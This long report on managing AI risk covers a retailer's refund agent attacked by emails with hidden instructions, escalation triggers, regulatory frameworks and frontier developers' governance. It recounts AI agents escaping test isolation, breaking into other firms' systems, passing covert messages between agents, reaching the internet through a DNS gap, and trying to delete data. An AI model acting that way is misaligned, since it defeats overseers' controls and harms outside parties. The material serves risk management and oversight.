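A rise in the number of fraudulent payments held by the refund check is a better warning than the filter's count, because it shows fraud that has already got past the first control. The check would hold about two fraudulent payments a week under the original estimate and about 23 under the new one. Since it stops half of the fraudulent payments that reach it, about one gets through for each one it holds. The warning is reliable only while the check's success rate stays near 50%, so staff still need to investigate a sample of paid refunds.

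The list should also cover known gaps in the evidence, so the analysts should report even a single confirmed attack that uses an attachment or another language. As another source of information, the FSB suggests tracking when people override an AI system and looking for patterns. If clerks keep rejecting refunds that the agent proposed, they may have noticed a trick that the analysts haven't.

In return, the risk team should tell analysts what happened to their messages. An analyst who never hears back can't learn which details were useful, and may reasonably stop including them.

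### Regular meetings

A weekly half-hour meeting is probably enough for the retailer. One analyst and one member of the risk team go through the new messages, agree on any changes to the estimates, and update the list of questions. If nothing has changed, they can finish in five minutes.

Once a month, the customer service manager and the engineering manager join them. The group compares the forecast with what happened, including the payments held and the results of investigating paid refunds. The managers can also mention changes the security team may not have heard about, such as a plan to relax the refund rules. Every quarter, the chief risk officer reports the main changes to the board's risk committee.

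The meetings can easily turn into a discussion of the latest security news. To prevent this, the chair can ask which register entry each item affects and move on if nobody can name one. An estimate above the limit should go out the same day, and the people with authority to pause refunds can do so without waiting for a meeting.

### NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (Megas and colleagues), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, covers much of this process. It describes what AI changes about each outcome in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as receiving threat intelligence, and gives each a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3.

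For organisations securing their own AI systems, receiving threat intelligence has a priority of 2. The draft recommends adding sources that a security team might not already follow, including OWASP, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It also recommends academic papers, because researchers are more likely to publish new prompt injection techniques in AI journals than in the usual security sources. The retailer therefore has to assign someone to read research papers or pay a firm that does.

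The draft gives a priority of 1 to recording threats and their likelihood and impact. But the next step, using those records to understand inherent risk and decide what to deal with first, has a priority of 3. The draft's only comment on this step for securing AI systems is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." It is therefore much more helpful on where to find threat information than on how to turn it into a risk estimate.

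This choice is defensible because the arithmetic is the same for an AI agent as for any other system, but the inputs are harder to obtain. Megas and colleagues themselves warn that it can be difficult or impossible to predict the effect of a change to a model without making the change and testing the result.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and plans substantial changes. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, the agency said it would prefer to remove the priorities altogether. Priorities vary between sectors and could soon become outdated. A low priority might also make it harder for a security team to get money for something that its own organisation considers critical.

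Some commenters also worried that the phrase about standard practices was ambiguous and could hide how AI changes a risk. NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is clearer, but it gives organisations no more help with estimating risk.

Participants in a January workshop also said AI terms need to be consistent, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). The project's page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* because the government switched to the term "Super Intelligence", lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Until the next draft appears, the retailer can use the list of sources but shouldn't base its plans on the priority numbers.

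### Sharing incidents and near misses

A company can learn about an attack from another company's loss before suffering one itself. The FSB's June 2026 proposals encouraged financial institutions to share information about AI incidents, near misses, worsening performance, threats and lessons learned, according to AIUC. The final version came out on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recommends information-sharing as one measure against AI-specific cyber threats. The practices are voluntary and meant for financial institutions, so they don't apply to the retailer.

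One of the FSB's case studies shows why near misses are worth sharing. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. Another company that learns of this could test its own similar agents before an attacker tries to manipulate them.

AIUC supports the proposals but wants institutions to classify incidents the same way. Its scheme covers the source of the failure, what went wrong, the consequences, how and when someone noticed, the system's configuration and suppliers, the control that limited the loss, and what the company did afterwards. Suppose the retailer's refund check holds a fraudulent payment of $180. The entry would list malicious use as the source, the filter as the control that failed, and "avoided harm" as the consequence. It would also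 name the model, which would interest other companies that rent it.

The proposal makes sense, although AIUC publishes its own standard for AI agents and would probably benefit from more formal assessment. If one bank records an attack as an "AI error" and another records the same attack as "fraud", people are unlikely to connect the two records.

The scheme lacks the count of attempts or transactions that a risk team needs. Twenty near misses in a thousand refunds would be alarming, but twenty in ten million might not be. Without the total, other companies can learn that an attack is possible but can't estimate how often it works.

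Companies also have reasons not to share reports. A report may reveal customers' data, help other attackers or provide evidence for a lawsuit, and AIUC accepts that any sharing scheme needs safeguards for confidentiality and legal privilege. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that looks hard for near misses and reports them honestly can appear less safe than one that never looks. The number of shared reports may therefore be a poor measure of how common an attack is, but other companies can still use the reports to decide what to test on their own systems.

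## Acting when threats change between reviews

The one-page message gives the retailer's customer service manager a problem that can't wait for the next scheduled review. Expected refund fraud has risen to $180,000 a year, above the board's ceiling of $25,000, and the acceptance the manager signed may not expire for months. The company needs a faster procedure for cases like this, and it should agree on the procedure before one arises.

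### What waiting costs

The new technique adds $165,000 a year to the expected loss, or about $452 a day. If the manager waits for a review 90 days away, the delay costs about $40,700. Acting in two days cuts that to about $900.

Total fraud, including the $15,000 a year the manager had already accepted, is now about $493 a day. At that rate the retailer would reach the board's annual limit in 51 days, so a quarterly review could come too late even if it led to a sensible decision.

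The manager doesn't have to switch the agent off. Another option is to lower the $200 limit on refunds without approval, so that the mean loss per fraud falls from $150 to $20:

20,000 × 20% × 60% × 50% × $20 = $24,000 a year

That is within the board's risk appetite. A limit of $20 would be low enough, because no unapproved refund could exceed it. But clerks would have to approve many more refunds, and the calculation assumes they turn down the larger fraudulent claims, which they won't always do.

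The lower limit prevents about $427 of fraud a day, so at $3 of staff time per approval, it pays for itself if it adds fewer than about 140 approvals a day. A large retailer might well have more. But it couldn't simply settle on a limit of $50, because with 1,200 frauds a year the mean loss has to stay below $21 to keep within the ceiling.

The margin is also thin. If fraudsters sent 5% more emails, the expected loss would pass $25,000 again. If the filter stopped only 26% of attacks, the low end of the range from its test, the loss would be $29,600. The lower limit is therefore a stopgap while the security team looks for something better.

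Delay is a problem for technically expert organisations too. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The urgent route

The procedure starts with a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that requires the organisation to reassess a risk or act. The retailer's acceptance record already lists "frauds well above two a week", but an exact number is better because an analyst on a night shift would otherwise have to decide what "well above" means.

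The retailer can base its trigger on the number of fraudulent payments that the refund check holds each week, normally about two but about 23 under the new technique. If frauds arrive independently, five or more would occur by chance in a week two or three times a year, but eight or more less than once in a decade. A trigger of eight would therefore catch the new technique in the first week and cause few false alarms, though there would be some because fraudsters tend to send emails in bursts.

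A weekly trigger of eight held payments would miss a slower rise. The board's ceiling works out to only about three a week, so the retailer also needs a monthly count with a lower threshold.

When a trigger fires, the customer service manager can restrict the agent immediately. If the manager can't be reached within a set time, such as 30 minutes, the analyst on duty can restrict it instead. The engineering manager also has to build a simple way to change the limit, because authority to lower it is of little use if the change takes a week of programming.

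The manager can lower the limit without being sure that the alarm is real. If the extra approvals cost $100 a day, lowering it makes sense even if there is only a one-in-four chance that the new attack is under way.

Within two days, an analyst and a member of the risk team produce a joint estimate, using the same method that gave the $180,000 figure. The estimate can be rough, because it only has to show whether the risk is above the ceiling and whether the restriction brings it back below. Even the most favourable result from the filter's test gave a loss of $135,000, so a larger test could wait.

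The manager can then sign a temporary acceptance of $24,000 a year in expected fraud, with the lower limit in place. The acceptance covers the two weeks until the teams plan to repeat their test, or about $920 of expected fraud. As with the original acceptance, if nobody renews it, the agent can no longer pay refunds without approval.

The full review comes after the repeat test. The risk team checks the evidence thoroughly, and the manager decides whether to replace the filter, add another control or restore the $200 limit. Restoring the limit should require as much evidence as the original acceptance did, including a joint test against the new technique. The review should also cover whether the trigger fired early enough.

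### What the manager can delegate

The retailer can safely delegate actions that reduce the fraud risk and are easy to reverse. If an analyst lowers the limit by mistake, clerks do some unnecessary work and a few customers wait. If an analyst raises it by mistake, they give away the company's money and accept a risk on the manager's behalf.

| Decision | Who can make it at once | What happens next |
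|---|---|---|
| Lower the refund limit or pause automatic refunds | Customer service manager, or the analyst on duty if the manager is out of reach | The manager confirms or reverses an analyst's decision the next day |
| Send more emails to a clerk by tightening the filter | Security team | The manager hears how many honest complaints it delays |
| Settle the quick estimate | Risk team | The full review replaces it |
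| Accept a risk below the ceiling for two weeks | Customer service manager only | The agent loses its refund power if the acceptance lapses |
| Raise the refund limit again | Customer service manager only | The risk team first confirms the new estimate |
| Accept a risk above the ceiling | Senior management or the board only | Refunds stay restricted until they decide |

Restricting an AI system isn't always the safe choice. Switching off an agent that processes refunds might cause annoying delays, but switching off one that sorts a hospital's urgent messages could harm patients. The hospital's managers would need to make sure staff could take over the sorting before they gave anyone the authority to switch the agent off.

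*Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), a joint paper by two Australian financial regulators, suggests that boards ask whether they have made key escalation, shutdown, recovery and communications decisions before an incident, and whether they have tested them under pressure. The regulators call it a "priority gap" if people would first debate those decisions during an incident. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks and insurers, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) oversees markets and financial services. Their paper resulted from nine roundtables on the most capable AI models, which they held in June and July 2026 with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations.

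The roundtable participants, who run such firms, thought that weak escalation and delegation arrangements could be as disruptive as weak technical controls. The regulators offer no measurements to support this view, but the retailer's figures are consistent with it, since a 90-day wait for a decision costs more than the board's limit for the whole year.

The joint paper mostly summarises what participants said. It still has some force because it refers firms to APRA's existing, binding standards on operational risk and information security, as Corrs' *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* points out. Corrs, a law firm, advises companies to run an exercise on escalation authority and shutdown rights and have the board approve the results. ASIC had already asked firms in May to make sure they could escalate decisions "at pace", according to Ashurst's *APRA and ASIC Sound the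 AI Alarm for Boards and Executives*.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Managers learn of some threats from other organisations, whose claims they then have to judge. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It also said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

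Anthropic started Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model widely. The project gave selected organisations access so that they could secure important software. Murdoch reported for Reuters that members included Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. Anthropic could widen access later if its fears proved exaggerated, but it couldn't undo attacks carried out with a public model. The restriction was therefore reasonable even if Anthropic was unsure of its own findings.

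Outsiders had much less evidence. According to a later APRA speech, people wondered whether the announcement was a hoax or "just great PR". Independent evidence arrived gradually. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, at a time when other models were also improving quickly. By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Insurance Journal reported the same month that the early fears were looking overstated.

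The research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on 11 June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unsure how much the model had improved the discovery of flaws. Reports of new vulnerabilities had risen sharply under Project Glasswing, but so had spending on the search, and more spending leads to more bugs being found, whatever the model.

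A bank that waited for this review before acting would have lost two months. The bank also didn't need to settle whether Anthropic's claims were accurate or somewhat inflated, because patching promptly and exposing fewer systems to the internet made sense either way. It couldn't rely on the restriction for long either. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that other models were catching up, including open-weight ones that anybody can download. Uren reads a June warning from the Five Eyes agencies as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from attackers.

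For the retailer, the announcement barely changes the risk of refund fraud, since fraudsters who email hidden instructions don't need to break any software. It matters more for the risk of a customer database leak, which the risk team had put at 0.5% a year. Nobody can measure whether better hacking tools have doubled that chance, but if the board would pay for tighter database restrictions whether the chance is 0.5% or 1%, the security team can start work on them in April.

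Participants told APRA and ASIC that Anthropic's blog post had been a "crystallising moment" for many boards. A company would be safer if its written procedures required a quick review after credible news of this kind, rather than relying on a director to notice it.

### Encryption warnings without the details

Organisations had less information in December, when the US government warned them about encryption. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* on 2 December. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

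On the same day, the NSA urged owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. It also told them to find and remove several older methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two messages seemed contradictory to many readers (Kobie, 2026, *Confused by warnings?*).

The messages are compatible if the readers have different secrets to protect. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains that the NSA worries about adversaries who record encrypted communications now and decrypt them decades later, because some of its information must stay secret for 75 years or more. Bellovin isn't much concerned about who might read an Amazon purchase history in 75 years.

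Further statements confirmed the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it new and valid but declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms either, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

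*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected experts' attempts to work out what had been discovered. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, one of the two main kinds of encryption on the web. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA, the other main kind, was affected too. But Bellovin noted that the NSA still accepts RSA with long enough keys, which suggests that nobody has made progress against it.

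The official statements were reliable but vague, and the detailed interpretations were partly guesswork. A company that relied on Valsorda's inference and replaced only its elliptic curves might have had to do the work twice. It made more sense to start with steps that would help whichever algorithm was weak.

The retailer can first list where it uses encryption and who supplies it. Its cloud host, payment provider and software vendors will supply much of it, so the security team asks each of them when they will switch. The team then ranks the data by how long it has to stay secret, which puts identity documents ahead of records of kettle sales. If the identity documents must stay private for ten years and the switch takes two, an attack at any time in the next twelve years could expose some of them.

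This order matches the advice from NIST (2026), which told organisations to act "with both urgency and care" and deal with high-risk and critical systems first. The security team should also make algorithms easy to replace, because researchers expect attacks to improve. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them.

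How quickly the best-informed companies act is also useful evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are, and they brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems, which suggests a timescale of months. They have more engineers than a retailer does, but they are also more attractive targets.

The retailer can record its position as a temporary acceptance. The owner of each system agrees to keep its present encryption until, say, the end of March, while the security team completes the list. The acceptance ends early if an official body names an algorithm the company uses, if somebody publishes a working attack, or if NIST moves up the retirement date for an older standard. The risk team doesn't have to invent a probability that only a small group could estimate. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm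 as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts recommending a similar balance. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly to new algorithms.

### When the fix causes the failure

A company can also act too fast. Soghoian warns that changing encryption in a rush would cost more than a planned change and could take important systems down. Failures at several large organisations in November had shown how easily systems can go down without an attacker.

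*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes the outages. On 11 November a fault disrupted Microsoft's email and workplace tools. Microsoft traced the fault partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Two days later a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the US for more than four hours. A software bug then delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and Apple blamed an internal update for problems with its services.

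The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its outage was not caused by AI.

The incident most clearly connected with hurried security work happened at the NSA, where an internal classified network went down on 17 November. The agency said this happened during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" after the patching.

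Patching slowly can be dangerous. Google has reported that attackers use AI to study security patches and work out which flaws they fix, so a published patch can help criminals attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The security team has to compare the danger of leaving a flaw open with the danger of installing a faulty patch.

Suppose the retailer's filter supplier offers an urgent update, and testing it properly takes three days. With the $200 limit in place, those three days cost about $1,360 in extra fraud. If skipping the tests added a 5% chance of an outage costing $50,000, rushing would cost $2,500 on average, so testing would be worthwhile, though not by much.

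Lowering the refund limit first makes the choice easier. The expected loss is then only $9,000 a year above the original estimate, or about $75 over three days of testing. The engineers can try the update on a small share of the email, check that honest complaints still get through, and keep the old version ready.

A company can't always gain time this way. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the payment tool and no setting blocks them, the engineers may have to choose between an untested patch and switching the tool off. The customer service manager should make that choice with them, because either option could stop refunds altogether.

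### Security alone or a joint decision

A security team that acts alone can respond in minutes. Its analysts see the attack first and understand how it works. But they may not know that the company has just promised customers same-day refunds, or that half of the customer service staff are on holiday. They also have a reason to restrict too much for too long, as does a security chief with a veto over launches.

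A joint decision draws on the manager's knowledge of customers and the risk team's view of the whole company. But it takes longer, and people can put off a difficult choice by asking for another test.

In a case of refund fraud, the security team would save less than $900 by lowering the limit within an hour instead of waiting two days for a joint decision. The analyst on duty can therefore reasonably spend half an hour trying to reach the manager. Leaving the decision to the quarterly review would cost much more.

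The customer database is different because an attacker could copy it in one night and the retailer could never get the copy back. The risk team puts the cost at $10 million. The board should authorise the security team to cut off the agent's access to orders as soon as it sees signs of copying, without calling anyone first. The customer service manager should hear about it straight away and decide with both teams when to restore access.

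Analysts will hesitate to use this authority if they expect trouble over a false alarm. Managers should say in advance that they will not punish anyone for restricting a system after a trigger has fired, even if the suspected attack turns out to be a harmless fault. Too many false alarms are a reason to change the trigger.

The retailer should also run drills. On a quiet morning, the risk team can announce as an exercise that the refund check has held eight fraudulent payments this week, then time how long it takes someone to lower the limit. If only one engineer knows how to do it and that person is on a plane, it is much better to find out during a drill than during a real attack.

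## How frontier AI developers divide the work

The retailer rents its model from a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Like the retailer, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind need some people to build protections and others to judge what could still go wrong. But a developer has to guard against its own model as well as criminals, and much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the company.

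### What is different at a developer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models got around the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how OpenAI's models used an internal service that supplies software components. The models wrote files to the service to pass messages between agents that should have been separate, and they also reached the internet through it. The service became unstable and stopped working on 4 July, and OpenAI began its security response the next day.

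Security teams mostly watch for unauthorised people, but here the intruder was already running on the company's computers with the company's permission. A single shared service also defeated both the separation between the agents and the separation between the agents and the internet. Anyone who had counted these as independent protections would have made the same mistake the retailer made in its first estimate of refund fraud.

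Theft is also a bigger worry for a developer. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. They can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. As with the retailer's customer database, nobody can get the copy back.

Refund fraud costs the retailer money, so its board has good reason to set a sensible ceiling. A developer's board has less reason to do so, because most victims of a severe incident involving its model would probably have no connection with the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for example, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

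Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and removes a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage in compensation, its own expected loss is $500,000 a year, and a board that considered only the company's money would turn the safeguard down.

### Security, safety research and risk governance

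Developers also employ safety researchers, whom a retailer doesn't need. The researchers' work overlaps with the security team's, since both try to stop a model from doing harm.

| | Security team | Safety research team | Risk governance team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can anyone steal the model, and can the model get out? | Does the model behave as intended, and could anyone tell if it didn't? | Is the remaining risk acceptable, and who has agreed to it? |
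| Typical work | Isolated test environments, access controls, encryption | Training methods, detectors for bad behaviour, tests of dangerous abilities | Thresholds, risk reports, records of decisions |
| Likely blind spot | Harmful requests from a customer with a valid account | Flaws in the computers that run the model | Technical evidence that its staff can't check |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws a similar boundary in a report on safeguards. The report covers changes to a model and the system around it, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and leaves out organisational security and risk governance. Filtering nevertheless needs all three teams. Researchers do the filtering, but its value depends partly on the security team, because someone who steals the weights can teach the model the missing material. The risk team has to allow for both the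 filtering and the possibility of theft.

Monitoring is harder to assign because a strange action during training might come from a software fault, an outside attacker or a model pursuing the wrong goal, and a different team is best placed to recognise each. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes paging the safety, security and research teams together when monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

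This is a sensible default, because the work stops without anyone first having to persuade others. It is also expensive, as OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A head of research would face that cost every day, which is a good reason for someone else to decide how much monitoring is enough.

### The EU's four duties

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is unusually specific about who should do what. It is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with duties under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet those duties. Its Measure 8.1 divides responsibility much as the three lines model does.

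| Duty | Who holds it at a developer | Nearest equivalent at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | The executives who run research and products, and the managers under them | The customer service manager |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | The chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Internal audit |

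The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk. Otherwise, that executive could be checking a risk assessment that their own launch depends on.

A developer that follows this allocation is presumed to comply with Measure 8.1, but it may divide the duties differently if it can defend its choice. Smaller companies only need to give one executive the monitoring task. Even under this allocation, a risk executive who stays out of research may report to a chief executive who badly wants the launch.

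Measure 8.2 may matter as much in practice. It requires developers to give the people with these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer's risk staff can't test a large model without access to many expensive chips, whereas a retailer's risk team can learn a lot by reading emails.

### Deciding what is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, a developer defines tiers of risk in advance, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current abilities. The developer then explains why staying within its limits keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin.

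The margin has to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a dangerous tier at completing 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its model completes 45% in tests. The testers think better prompting could add 10 percentage points and new tools could add another 8 over the next six months. The model could then reach 63%, so the developer should prepare as though it were already in the tier.

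Similarly, under its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

Under Measure 4.2, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable can't proceed until it has added protections and assessed the risk again. It may have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market. But the developer writes its own risk tiers and the Code requires it only to justify them, which is a much weaker check than having a regulator set them.

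The developer also reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. These conditions work like the triggers in the retailer's acceptance record. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if one of them occurs, if the model's abilities or uses change materially, or if new evidence undermines the earlier tests.

A serious incident or near miss is another ground for an update, even if it involves "a similar model" at another company. The break-in at Hugging Face was arguably a reason for OpenAI's competitors to review their own reports. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The retailer would see a published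 summary at most, so it still has to run its own tests when its supplier changes the model.

### Protecting the weights

Measure 6.1 requires developers to set a "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers their protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders as well as outside attackers who don't work for a government. The risk team can use the written goal to see which attackers nobody is trying to stop.

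In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3 was a set of protections for models above certain danger thresholds. The wording of the standard matters because the same security controls can meet the narrower goal but not the wider one.

OpenAI encrypts its model weights, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to grant access only temporarily and to plant fake weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone touched them. It also planned tools that would let researchers work without handling the weights directly. Without such tools, researchers under deadline pressure will ask for exceptions, and each exception adds an account that a thief could use to reach the weights.

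Outside testers can find weaknesses that a company's own staff miss. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would work alongside OpenAI's own teams, using OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defences. Cathedral is therefore a partner as well as a tester, and its chief executive praised OpenAI in the announcement, so a risk team shouldn't treat the results as fully independent.

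The Code waives these security duties for a model less capable than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

How much protection is enough depends on risk appetite, so the security team shouldn't decide it alone. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets out the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

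This is more candid than most statements of residual risk. It also means Anthropic may knowingly operate with less protection than it thinks the industry needs.

### The companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights, how it manages risks from using its models internally, and which internal governance practices ensure this happens. The Act doesn't prescribe those practices, so a company could comply without a separate risk executive. It does require companies to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and to update officers and directors on the reports at least every quarter.

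OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code. It also keeps an older document, the *Preparedness Framework*, for its own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 separately from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes safeguards | The company sets public goals for security, safeguards and alignment in a roadmap | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends their type and level |
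| Who assesses the remaining risk | Internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it | The Safety Advisory Group advises, with outside experts where appropriate |
| Who can stop a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, which can reject the group's advice |
| What the board sees | The report, the decision and the internal criticism; in some cases it must approve the report | Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions |

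At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The retailer separates those decisions because a manager who wants to launch will find it easier to believe a low risk estimate. Anthropic's policy makes the officer responsible for carrying it out, but its governance section doesn't bar the officer from running research or products.

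The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, normally hear about the decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. That argument deserves extra scrutiny because several developers could each make it about the others, and all of them would go ahead.

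Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. This check takes little effort, and it means that many people who know the evidence could notice if an executive played down a danger.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and then advises on whether they are sufficient. Its members may be reluctant to conclude that safeguards they recommended are insufficient. The process can still lead OpenAI to cancel a model's release, as the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) shows.

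Before externally releasing a model that has reached one of the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), Google DeepMind must argue in writing that it has reduced the risk enough. Its staff write the argument, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate. This separates the writers from the judges more clearly than Anthropic's procedure does, although both groups work for the same company.

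A weakness of all these frameworks is that the company can rewrite them. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

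thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Both points have some force. A unilateral pause might achieve little, but a limit that a company drops when it becomes inconvenient never limited very much. The retailer's customer service manager can't raise the board's fraud ceiling. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

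### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

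Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevent behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but the company that reports a problem may just have looked harder for it, as with near misses.

In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. An agent working on a training task that involved searching had found a gap in the training environment's DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then blocked the route in two independent layers.

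If the alarm counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, the teams were about two hours past the 30-minute deadline that OpenAI had described in August. The company now has a central control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the September delay came after the alarm, while people were deciding what to do, and halting the model faster doesn't shorten that. In October, the independent evaluation group METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents.

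OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out three stages in a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
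| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Training the model to behave, automatic filters, monitoring |
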